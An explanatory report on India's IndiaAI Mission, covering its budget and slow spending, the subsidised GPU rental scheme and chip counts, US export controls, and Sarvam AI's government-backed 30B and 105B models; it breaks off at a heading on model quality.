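# The IndiaAI Mission: India's programme for sovereign computing power and foundation models

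## What the IndiaAI Mission is and how its money is divided

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year programme of the Indian government that subsidises access to AI chips and pays for Indian AI models. It also has budgets for startups, students, datasets, public-sector applications and safety research. The Union Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore. Indian official figures commonly use the crore (10 million) and the lakh (100,000). The outlay is therefore about 104 billion rupees, or roughly US$1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

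The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through IndiaAI, a division of the ministry's Digital India Corporation. In the announcement on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, the government gave the aim as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". These are separate goals, since a hospital in Pune can use an American model for Indian patients. Making AI in India takes computing power, data and people who know how to train a model, and most of the Mission's budget goes to these. The finance minister's speech for the 2026-27 budget focused on the second goal. *India AI Mission*, a budget analysis from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, counted eleven references to AI in the speech, all concerning uses such as farming, education and accessibility.

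### Chips, training and models

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays most of the cost of training before anyone uses the model, whereas inference adds a small cost for every request.

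Training and inference both consist mostly of simple arithmetic on a huge number of values at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw computer graphics, are very good at this, and most AI models train and run on them. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. Running 100 GPUs for a day uses 2,400 GPU-hours.

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models matter to a government worried about dependence, because a developer cannot easily take back a model that others have already downloaded.

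### Three meanings of "sovereign"

Indian officials often describe the Mission's models as sovereign. Broadly, sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep using and changing without another country's permission, but people use the word for three conditions that do not always go together:

- **Located in India:** the computers and the data are on Indian soil.
- **Controlled from India:** Indian institutions decide who may use the system and how to change it, and nobody abroad can switch it off.
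- **Made in India:** Indian teams built it, whether "it" is the model or the chip.

An American company's data centre in Mumbai is located in India but largely controlled from abroad. The 2026-27 budget encourages this arrangement with a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. A Chinese open-weight model on a ministry's own servers in Delhi is located in India and, for most purposes, controlled from India, but it was made in China. When a Bengaluru startup trains a model from scratch on GPUs from the American company Nvidia, the model is made in India but the chips are not.

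When officials call a model "sovereign", they mostly mean that it is made in India, and they now use the word more or less interchangeably with "indigenous". In its announcement, the Cabinet promised "indigenous" models and the "tech sovereignty of India" without defining either. In February 2026 the government's press office, PIB, linked "technological self-reliance" to models trained on Indian data and languages. The same month, MeitY presented its shortlist of twelve model-building teams as a step towards sovereign capability, according to the agency report *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs*. By July the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was telling Parliament of 20 "indigenous sovereign" model proposals, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

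"Sovereign" has a different meaning when applied to hardware. MeitY's targets for the Mission include 3,000 GPUs of "sovereign" computing infrastructure to supplement those supplied by private cloud companies. The contrast with private companies suggests that the ministry means control. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026), which reports a minister's written reply, notes that GPUs come mainly from one country, so "sovereign" can hardly mean made in India. A model can therefore be sovereign in the sense officials usually intend even if every chip it runs on is imported, but the next round of training is then exposed to foreign suppliers and export rules.

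### The seven parts

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) set out the Mission's budget for the upper house of Parliament. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reprinted the same figures on 30 March 2026 in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The figures are five-year plans made in 2024. The shares below are calculated from these official amounts.

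| Part | Purpose and main targets | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to 10,000 or more GPUs; a marketplace for AI services | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 15–20 Indian models, including some above 100 billion parameters | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for 1,050 AI and "deep tech" startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Support for 13,500 students and researchers; 570 teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
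| Application Development | 25 applied projects on public-sector problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A shared platform for non-personal data; data units in 50 ministries and departments | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI; a safety institute | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | |

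In practice, much of the 44% budgeted for compute also supports model building, so the compute and model budgets overlap more than the table shows. A team that wins support to build a model mainly needs GPU time, which is subsidised from the compute budget. Takshashila found in February 2026 that more than 85% of the compute subsidy given by then had gone to Indian generative models.

The size of the compute budget has also drawn criticism. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) applied a standard test for subsidies, asking whether the subsidised activity would happen without public money. He argued that the state would do better to spend on data, because computing gets cheaper every year whatever India does and a GPU is close to scrap within about eight years. His point about ageing chips has limited force, because private cloud companies own most of the GPUs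 in the scheme and the Mission subsidises the rent. His point about falling prices is stronger, but a team that wants to train a model this year has to pay this year's price, and waiting would put it at a disadvantage in a fast-moving field.

The mission allocates nearly as much to startup financing as to models, but the financing is much less visible. Its best-publicised activity is a programme with two French institutions, the startup campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris, that helps only ten Indian AI startups enter European markets.

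Safe and Trusted AI has the smallest budget, about a fifth of the allowance for overheads. Its first round funded eight projects at universities and a few other organisations, on topics including bias in health care, privacy, the auditing of algorithms and "machine unlearning" (making a trained model forget particular data). Lokmat Times reported that by spring 2026 a minister counted 13 responsible-AI projects under way. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reports that a second round had drawn over 400 applications by July 2025, and that the government had by then also invited expressions of interest in setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute.

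### From plan to cash

Discussions of the Mission constantly mix up four kinds of money.

*Planned* money is the ₹10,371.92 crore ceiling that the Cabinet set for the whole programme, and approving it did not transfer any money. *Budgeted* money is what the government allots for one financial year, which in India runs from April to March. The Ministry of Finance sets a budget estimate before the year starts and a revised estimate partway through. *Committed* money is what IndiaAI has promised to particular projects, for instance when it approves subsidised GPU time for a startup. *Received* money is what has reached IndiaAI.

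MeitY releases grants close to when they are needed, and any money its agencies have not used by the end of the year goes back to the Consolidated Fund, the central government's main account, instead of accumulating for later use.

The yearly figures come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)*, a review of MeitY's budget that the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented to Parliament on 16 March 2026.

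| Financial year (₹ crore) | MeitY asked for | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

The Ministry of Finance cut the Mission's budget for its first full year by more than two-thirds, and the Mission spent 11% of the reduced amount. Spending rose considerably in the second year, but after nine months it had reached about a third of the revised budget.

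The 2026-27 allocation is half of the previous year's budget estimate, which the committee used for its comparison. It is also 25% higher than that year's revised estimate, which was used by PRS, a research organisation that analyses legislation and budgets.

The latest figure for cash received is ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the outlay, according to a written answer to the upper house on 13 February (Unstarred Question 1668), as reported by the website veda.ng. This is roughly consistent with the committee's figure of ₹276.10 crore in recorded spending by the end of December, since another six weeks of releases could account for the difference. The written answer gave the planned budget for each part of the mission but not the spending, so outsiders cannot check whether compute is taking 44% of the money or much more.

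Takshashila wrote in early February 2026 that the Mission had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies. That looks wrong, because it is nearly three times the total cash IndiaAI had received. The figure almost certainly counts subsidies that IndiaAI had approved and would pay later.

If MeitY spent all of its revised 2025-26 budget and spends all of its 2026-27 allocation, total spending by March 2027 will be about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay, after three of the five financial years. Spending the rest on schedule would take more than ₹4,000 crore in each of the last two years, over four times the current annual budget. The skills part is funded for eight years, but this reduces the required increase only slightly. Unless yearly budgets rise sharply, the Mission will either run past its term or spend much less than its outlay.

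### The committee's complaint and the ministry's answer

The committee was unhappy about both the low allocations and the low spending. It was concerned that MeitY had failed to persuade the Ministry of Finance to provide the funds it requested across its programmes, and it listed the IndiaAI Mission among the schemes that had suffered "massive pruning". It also asked why spending was slow. It raised further concerns about expensive hardware, supply delays, the power and water that data centres consume, and the development of a sovereign AI model, a term it did not define.

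MeitY answered that the Mission was only in its second year. It said the early work of setting up institutions, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines had cost little, and that activity had since sped up. The ministry added that the India AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, had affected expenditure planning. On the halved request, it said that the Ministry of Finance bases allocations on past spending and existing liabilities, among other things, and that MeitY would ask for more money during the year.

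This account is fair for 2024-25, when the Mission had hardly anything to pay for. It also describes how slow spending in one year leads to a smaller budget in the next. The Mission's design probably also contributes, though MeitY did not mention it. Because private companies buy the chips and the government subsidises their use, IndiaAI can announce tens of thousands of GPUs long before it owes much money for them.

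Perhaps more tellingly, MeitY did not name the IndiaAI Mission when asked, elsewhere in its evidence, which schemes it had prioritised for 2026-27. It named electronics components, semiconductors, electronics and IT research, cyber security, and a network linking universities and government offices. The committee named the same five schemes when it urged MeitY to seek more funds.

### A proposed ₹20,000 crore fund

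Most of the original outlay is still unspent, but the government has been considering a larger sum. The Economic Times reported in September 2026 that officials were discussing a ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI and computing power, almost twice the Mission's budget. Later that month, K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, demanded a fair share of the fund for the state of Punjab, to pay for AI in agriculture, water management and the Punjabi language, according to Jagran's Hindi news story *20 हजार करोड़ के AI फंड* (2026).

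The number warrants some caution. In 2025 Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* relayed a Business Standard story, based on unnamed sources, about an AI mission of the same size, but the following budget allocated ₹1,000 crore to the IndiaAI Mission. In mid-October 2026 Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* still put the Mission at its original ₹10,371 crore. For now the new fund is a proposal and belongs in none of the four categories of money above.

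## How the government rents GPUs, and who uses them

The Mission owns very few chips. It finds private cloud companies that have GPUs or are willing to buy them, limits what they can charge, and pays part of the bill for users it approves. Officials call the approved companies "empanelled providers" and describe the GPUs they commit to the scheme as "onboarded", whether or not anyone has installed or used them.

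The state also owns some machines. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) listed 656 GPUs in two linked public supercomputers, and another 1,132 that a separate supercomputing programme was bringing into service. In August 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) for a data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is the computing power of roughly 550 to 1,100 Nvidia H100s, a common chip for training AI models, depending on which kind of arithmetic the ministry counted. Even 1,100 would be well short of the Mission's target of 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs.

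### From tender to approved user

On 16 August 2024 IndiaAI invited companies to offer computing time, and nineteen applied. It asked thirteen to present to a technical committee, which passed ten. The ten included Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, and data-centre specialists such as Yotta and E2E Networks. IndiaAI opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

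The lowest bid for each type of chip became its L1 rate. The lowest bidder joined the scheme first, and other companies could offer the same chip only if they matched that rate. When the lowest bidder cannot fill an order, the next lowest gets the chance to fill it, as Convergence Now explained.

This rule lowered prices, but it also reduced the number of GPUs on offer. The ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs. By March 2025, after they had decided which prices to match, 14,517 remained, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). CIO Insider reported that resellers of Amazon's cloud had refused to match the lowest bid on 2,400 H100s. Locuz, one of the resellers, had quoted ₹9,966 an hour for eight H100s, while E2E had quoted ₹1,360 for eight H100s of a slightly different version. MeitY has since invited new bids every quarter, at or below the existing L1 rates.

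Users apply through an online portal with a project proposal and an estimated bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Applicants have until the 25th, and the committee publishes its list on the 10th of the following month, so someone who applies on the 1st waits about 40 days. Successful applicants must start within 30 days or lose their approval. They pay their share of the bill directly to the provider.

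The entry rules are fairly strict for a scheme meant to widen access. IndiaAI requires startups to have AI experience and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent citation record, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

### What an hour costs

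The Mission pays up to 40% of the cost for most users. Companies chosen to build foundation models have had their own terms.

After the second round of bidding, PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) gave an L1 rate of ₹153 an hour for a single H100 SXM, the version usually used in large training clusters. After the 40% subsidy, the user pays ₹91.80, which matches the ₹92 that the minister quoted to Parliament in July 2025. Running 1,000 of these chips for 30 days would cost about ₹11 crore, of which the user would pay ₹6.6 crore and the Mission ₹4.4 crore. Users who commit for longer pay less, with an L1 rate of ₹134.10 an hour for a month's booking.

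Ministers more often advertise an average of ₹65 an hour. They have not published the calculation, but ₹65 after a 40% subsidy implies an average L1 rate of about ₹108, close to the ₹115.85 that MeitY reported after the first round. The average probably covers every type of chip in the scheme, including Nvidia's L4, a small inference chip that cost ₹45 an hour before subsidy, and Intel's Gaudi 2, at ₹57.60. Nvidia's B200, which is much more powerful than an H100, cost ₹323, or about ₹194 after subsidy. A team that budgeted ₹65 an hour for a training run would underestimate its bill by nearly a third on H100s and by two-thirds on B200s.

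MeitY told Parliament that the first bids were on average 42% below market prices, but some of the market prices in its tables are hard to believe. The tables list one H100 at ₹480 an hour and eight at ₹11,208, nearly three times as much per chip. E2E bid ₹170 per chip in both cases, so its discount appears as 65% for one chip and 88% for eight.

### Counting the chips

The government's headline number has nearly quadrupled from its original target, but the figures along the way do not all count the same thing.

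| Date | GPUs | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | The Cabinet's minimum target |
| January 2025 | 18,693 | Chips offered by the ten qualified bidders |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Chips offered at L1 rates |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Chips committed after the second round |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | "Onboarded" chips, as reported to Parliament |
| May 2026 | 45,081 | Chips in IndiaAI's table of providers |

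In May 2025 PIB reported a total of 34,333 GPUs, made up of 15,916 new ones and 18,417 existing ones. MeitY had counted only 14,517 ten weeks earlier, and the gap may be due to some first-round bidders agreeing late to match the lowest (L1) rates. A third round then added about 3,850 chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, an AI-written summary of an Economic Times report. That accounts exactly for the rise from 34,381 GPUs in July 2025 to 38,231. IndiaAI has not explained why its table lists nearly 7,000 more than the 38,231 total.

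The table does give the best picture of what companies have promised:

| Chips | Maker | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 16,496 | 36.6% |
| B200 | Nvidia | 8,192 | 18.2% |
| H200 | Nvidia | 7,916 | 17.6% |
| Trillium TPU | Google | 5,548 | 12.3% |
| L40S, L4 and A100 | Nvidia | 4,257 | 9.4% |
| MI300X and MI325X | AMD | 1,224 | 2.7% |
| Inferentia 2 and Trainium 1 | Amazon | 1,200 | 2.7% |
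| Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 | Intel | 248 | 0.6% |

The official total includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs but do similar work. Nearly three-quarters of the chips are H100s, H200s or B200s, all of which suit the training of large models. That is a better mix than Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, suggested. He told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that many of the available GPUs suit inference better than frontier training. But he was talking about chips that people can get, and many of those in the table may not have been running. In mid-2025, when the official total was above 34,000, providers had installed only about half of it, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Jio and CtrlS, another data-centre company, had not deployed any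 of theirs and had until August to do so.

### Idle chips and complaints of shortage

The most detailed figures on use come from a letter IndiaAI sent to providers, which the Economic Times reported in early 2026 but MeitY has not published. As veda.ng relayed the figures, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22% of the total). In February 2026 Takshashila put the number "in use" at 15,114, with just over 300 users. It may have counted all allocated GPUs, since its figure is closer to the letter's figure for assigned GPUs than to the one for running GPUs.

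By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects, an amount that 38,231 GPUs could supply in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the companies building foundation models, because one reported award to Sarvam AI, one of those companies, is for nearly twice as many hours.

Politicians and startups have complained that India does not have enough GPUs. In February 2026 the opposition MP Raghav Chadha told the upper house that computing power, above all GPUs, was the biggest constraint on India's AI ambitions, and called a national pool of about 34,000 very small, according to Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* (2026). He and the letter could both be right if companies have not installed all the GPUs they promised, or if startups cannot pay their 60% share for the installed ones. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise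 questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* blamed the low use on slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of identical GPUs for weeks. They must be in one place because they constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so a few spare chips at each of several providers are no substitute. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, said that a seven-day limit on leases put even fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) at risk. He also said that more than 60% of the startups seeking access wanted GPUs for inference (running a trained model). These startups need a predictable price for years, since they often promise their own customers fixed prices.

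The L1 rule may also contribute to the problem. A company that has to buy expensive chips and rent them out at the lowest price anyone bid has good reason to wait for a firm order before it installs them.

### New terms in October 2026

In October 2026 an official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government had accepted the providers' request to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial prices above the L1 rates. This should help the providers stay in business until Indian demand grows. It also makes the number of onboarded GPUs a poorer guide to what Indian users can get, since some may be rented to customers abroad.

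The other, larger change is that the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders in a new round for 10,000 GPUs, then pass it on to users as they apply. The government would then bear the loss from idle chips, which until now has fallen on the provider.

If the government bought every hour on 10,000 GPUs at the average L1 rate of about ₹115, it would pay roughly ₹1,000 crore a year, as much as the Mission's total allocation for 2026-27. Over five years the bill would exceed the Mission's whole compute budget, and newer chips would probably cost more than the average. At the normal subsidy, users would repay 60% of the cost of the hours they used. The policy makes sense if the main obstacle has been providers' reluctance to install chips without guaranteed income, but if it is that users cannot afford their share or do not qualify, the government will pay for many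 hours that nobody uses.

### Who gets the subsidy

The scheme looks quite broad by number of projects. Of the 190 approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small businesses, and 36 to academics, researchers and students, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

The subsidy is much more concentrated. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* reports an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for companies building foundation models accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidy, or 83%. Government departments and state-owned companies had 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows had ₹10.14 crore, or 0.8%, and some researchers' awards were worth only ₹18. Everyone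 else, including ordinary startups, had less than 4%.

In May 2026, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the total committed subsidy higher, at ₹1,325.87 crore. The later figure may be lower because some approvals lapsed when nobody used them in time.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accepted foundation models as a legitimate priority, but objected to giving them most of the support while researchers and small companies struggle for access. They also thought the process relied too heavily on committees. By contrast, Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, argued in Singh's article that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because the benefits of scale compound in frontier models.

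Training a large model takes far more computing than almost any academic project, so model builders would dominate the spending even if every researcher got everything they asked for. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that researchers are being denied computing power. Most of the pool is idle, so model builders cannot be crowding researchers out. The small sums for researchers are more worrying, because they suggest that few researchers are getting access. At the H100 rate, the subsidy on the largest automatically approved request is about ₹3 lakh, so ₹10.14 crore would cover some 330 such requests, which is few for a country with as many universities as India.

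Takshashila proposed giving users vouchers that they could spend with any cloud company meeting common technical standards. In return, users would publish their models and data. Vouchers would remove much of the waiting, but they would also weaken the government's bargaining power over price unless the cloud companies had to accept something like the L1 rate. In that case, some companies would presumably stay away, as Amazon's resellers did.

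### Is the pool large enough?

PIB said in March 2025 that the 18,693 GPUs offered by ten Indian companies were nearly nine times what the Chinese company DeepSeek had, and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. The DeepSeek comparison seems to use the 2,048 GPUs that the company reported using to train its V3 model. If so, PIB compared all the GPUs on offer in India's programme with those used for one training run.

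The chips are spread across fourteen providers, which matters more here than their total number. In IndiaAI's table, Yotta has 17,408, while eight of the others have between 1,000 and about 1,230 each. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, and companies have built larger sites since. Even in one building, the whole Indian pool would have been less than a quarter the size of the leading site of early 2025.

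The government replies that India has not needed that much so far. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said in March 2026 that India's roughly 62,000 GPUs, including those outside the Mission, had been adequate for training its first models (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). He expected the country might need 200,000 as millions of people began to use AI services. This answer is reasonable if India wants capable models for its own languages and public services, but weak if it hopes to compete with the leading American companies, which are also expanding.

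### Imported chips and American rules

All the chips in IndiaAI's table come from five American companies. In March 2026, MeitY said that GPUs come mainly from one country, but did not name it. NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* repeated the remark. Taken literally, the remark refers to Taiwan, where Nvidia has most of its advanced chips made, but the United States decides who may buy them.

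In January 2025, India had a warning of what that could mean. The US Commerce Department, in the last days of the Biden administration, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced GPUs freely, and China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. India was in the middle group, where imports were capped at roughly 50,000 GPUs per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The cap was not much larger than the Mission's present pool.

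The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, days before companies had to comply. Exports to India went back under the October 2023 controls, which require licences for China, Russia and some other countries but generally not for India. If the US tightened its controls again, chips already in Indian data centres would keep working. But new restrictions could block later purchases, which matters because AI companies replace their chips every few years.

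Some of the pool is under foreign control. IndiaAI's table lists Google Cloud as the underlying provider for two Indian companies that together account for 9,056 chips, a fifth of the total.

India's own chip plans will not end this dependence soon. The government is supporting Indian processors and AI accelerators based on RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone can use without a licence. It has also approved twelve semiconductor manufacturing projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (1.64 trillion rupees), three of which had begun commercial production by August 2026. The most prominent, Tata Electronics' factory in Gujarat, is due to make chips at 28 to 110 nanometres, where smaller numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's H100 uses a 4-nanometre process, several generations ahead of anything planned for the Gujarat plant. The factory could make chips for cars,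 appliances and telecoms equipment, but a competitive Indian AI chip would still have to be made abroad.

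## Sarvam AI and the other companies chosen to build models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models and had apparently cost far less to build. Ten days later MeitY invited Indian startups and researchers to propose foundation models. The call drew 67 proposals at first, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and the total later passed 500.

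### Selection and terms

MeitY asked for language models of any size, or multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), trained on Indian datasets. It said it would judge proposals on the team's record, the plan for data and model design, the timetable, the proposed uses, compliance with data protection law, the prospects for growth and the budget. The announcement set no minimum benchmark score. MeitY promised to consider proposals in the order they arrived, which favoured companies that already had a team and a plan.

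Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in Bengaluru in 2023, and it was the first company the government chose, in April 2025. The government added Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai in May. By February 2026 there were twelve teams, and by July the government had identified 20 proposals for support, twelve for large models and eight for small ones. In his July reply to Parliament, the minister called the twelve "large language models", while *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* describes them as "large multimodal models" in a second reply two weeks later. The second label fits better, since Gnani's model converts speech to speech and another company, Avataar AI, has built one that generates video.

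Companies on the list are not guaranteed GPUs. According to an analysis by ThePrint, cited by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, only nine model builders had received approval for subsidised computing by 8 October 2026.

The January 2025 announcement offered grants and computing credits, which the government would release as a team met its milestones. The government could also invest in a company by mutual agreement, and companies could raise money elsewhere. Recipients keep the intellectual property in their models. The announcement did not require them to publish their models' parameters and set no limits on what else they could sell.

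### Sarvam's GPU deal

Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from Yotta for about six months. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the cost at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of the cost.

These numbers are consistent with the tender prices. Running 4,096 GPUs day and night for half a year uses 17.9 million GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour cost about ₹138. The lowest bid for a six-month booking of the same chip in the first round of tenders was ₹139.

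Sarvam's share would have been about ₹148 crore, more than three times its revenue of ₹45.1 crore in the year to March 2026 and over 40% of the roughly $40 million it had raised before that year. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported that the company had since raised $234 million in a round led by the Indian IT company HCLTech and another $75 million from Nvidia, at a valuation of $1.51 billion. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) gave a higher total of $345 million for the year, out of $399 million raised by all startups building AI for Indian languages. The subsidy equals only about 3% of what private investors have invested, but it came a year earlier, when Sarvam could hardly have afforded the training runs.

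In return for the subsidy, the government received compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must be converted into shares rather than repaid in cash. In June 2026, officials expected the debentures to convert into a 1–2% stake in the company during the funding round then under way, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which relayed an Economic Times report. An official said the state had to receive something of value for the Mission's support, even though that support was not a cash investment. A stake that small would give the government a share of any profit but little say in what Sarvam does.

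### Did the government pay 40%, 100% or 25%?

The best-supported figure for the Mission's discount on Sarvam's GPU costs is 40%. It matches the reported bill, and Kumar gave the same figure when he defended the company in November 2026.

The 100% figure comes from an unnamed source who told the news site Moneycontrol in 2025 that the government would pay the full cost of training foundation models and 40% of the cost of other work, such as inference. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* and Outlook Business repeated the claim, although Outlook Business's own figures for Sarvam work out to a 40% subsidy.

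The source may have meant that the government would cover the full bill, partly as a subsidy and partly as an investment. The size of the expected stake offers some support for this reading. At about ₹94 to the dollar, 1–2% of Sarvam is worth roughly ₹140–280 crore, well above the ₹98.68 crore subsidy. Investing the other 60% of the bill would buy about 1% of the company, and investing the whole bill would buy about 1.7%. But convertible debt often turns into shares at a discount to the price that new investors pay, which could also explain why the stake is worth more than the subsidy.

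Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), an official overview from February, gives the lowest figure. It describes startups as receiving subsidised computing, with grants and equity together covering at most a quarter of the cost. This cannot be the total for Sarvam, which had already received 40%. It could be extra help on top of the usual discount or a less generous rate for companies chosen later, but which one is unclear from the document.

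### The missing GPU-hours

Sarvam's allocation alone is nearly twice the 93.18 lakh GPU-hours (9.3 million) that ministers reported to Parliament for 237 projects.

The subsidy figures don't support the obvious explanation, that the total leaves out the model builders. By October 2026 IndiaAI had committed about ₹217 crore in subsidies to everyone else, which is ₹233 an hour across 93.18 lakh hours. That is more than the full hourly price of an H100, let alone 40% of it.

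A mislabelled unit would explain the number better. If the ministers' figure of 93.18 lakh was in GPU-days, the total would be about 224 million GPU-hours. The ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies that IndiaAI reported in May 2026 would then come to ₹59 an hour. That is 40% of ₹148, which is within the hourly price range for an H100 (₹134–153, depending on the length of the booking). This is a guess from the arithmetic, since MeitY has not published a breakdown. Either way, 93.18 lakh GPU-hours cannot be all the computing that the Mission has paid for.

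### The 30B and 105B models

Sarvam used its GPUs to train two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and released both in March 2026. The second has fewer parameters than the 120 billion announced earlier, but it meets the Mission's aim of supporting some models above 100 billion parameters. Anyone can download, change and sell the models under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the smaller model can take in 32,000 tokens at once and the larger one 128,000, where a token is a word or part of a word.

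Both models use a "mixture of experts" design. Much of each model consists of small sub-networks called experts, with 128 in each layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. The 30B model therefore uses only 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes little computing power to run. It powers Samvaad, Sarvam's platform for automated conversations, while the 105B model powers Indus, the company's chat assistant.

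Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company trained the two models. Sarvam trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion. The data included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and multilingual material, and much of the effort went to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam also generated much artificial text for training. It then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on records of software agents at work. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted problems in mathematics, coding and web search and were rewarded for good answers. Sarvam filtered out problems that were too easy or that earlier versions never solved, because the models learned little from either kind.

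The final training runs probably needed only a small part of the 17.9 million GPU-hours. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, the main training of the 30B model would take about 160,000 H100-hours at good efficiency. The 105B model would take perhaps half a million if it uses around 10 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training of its much larger V3 model. Experiments, generating synthetic data, reinforcement learning and failed runs can easily use more computing than the final run, especially for a first-time team, but Sarvam's allowance was still generous.

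Sarvam wrote that it had developed and run every stage of training in-house. Nvidia says that its engineers helped build the models and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia's software libraries. Both accounts can be true if "in-house" means that Sarvam's staff designed and ran the training with outside tools and advice. The 105B model also uses methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both to compress the data it stores about a long text and as the basic approach to reinforcement learning. Most AI companies use each other's published methods, so this does not make the models less Indian in the sense that officials usually mean. But Sarvam depends heavily on one American company, because Nvidia is now its chip supplier, technical adviser and shareholder.

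### How good are they?

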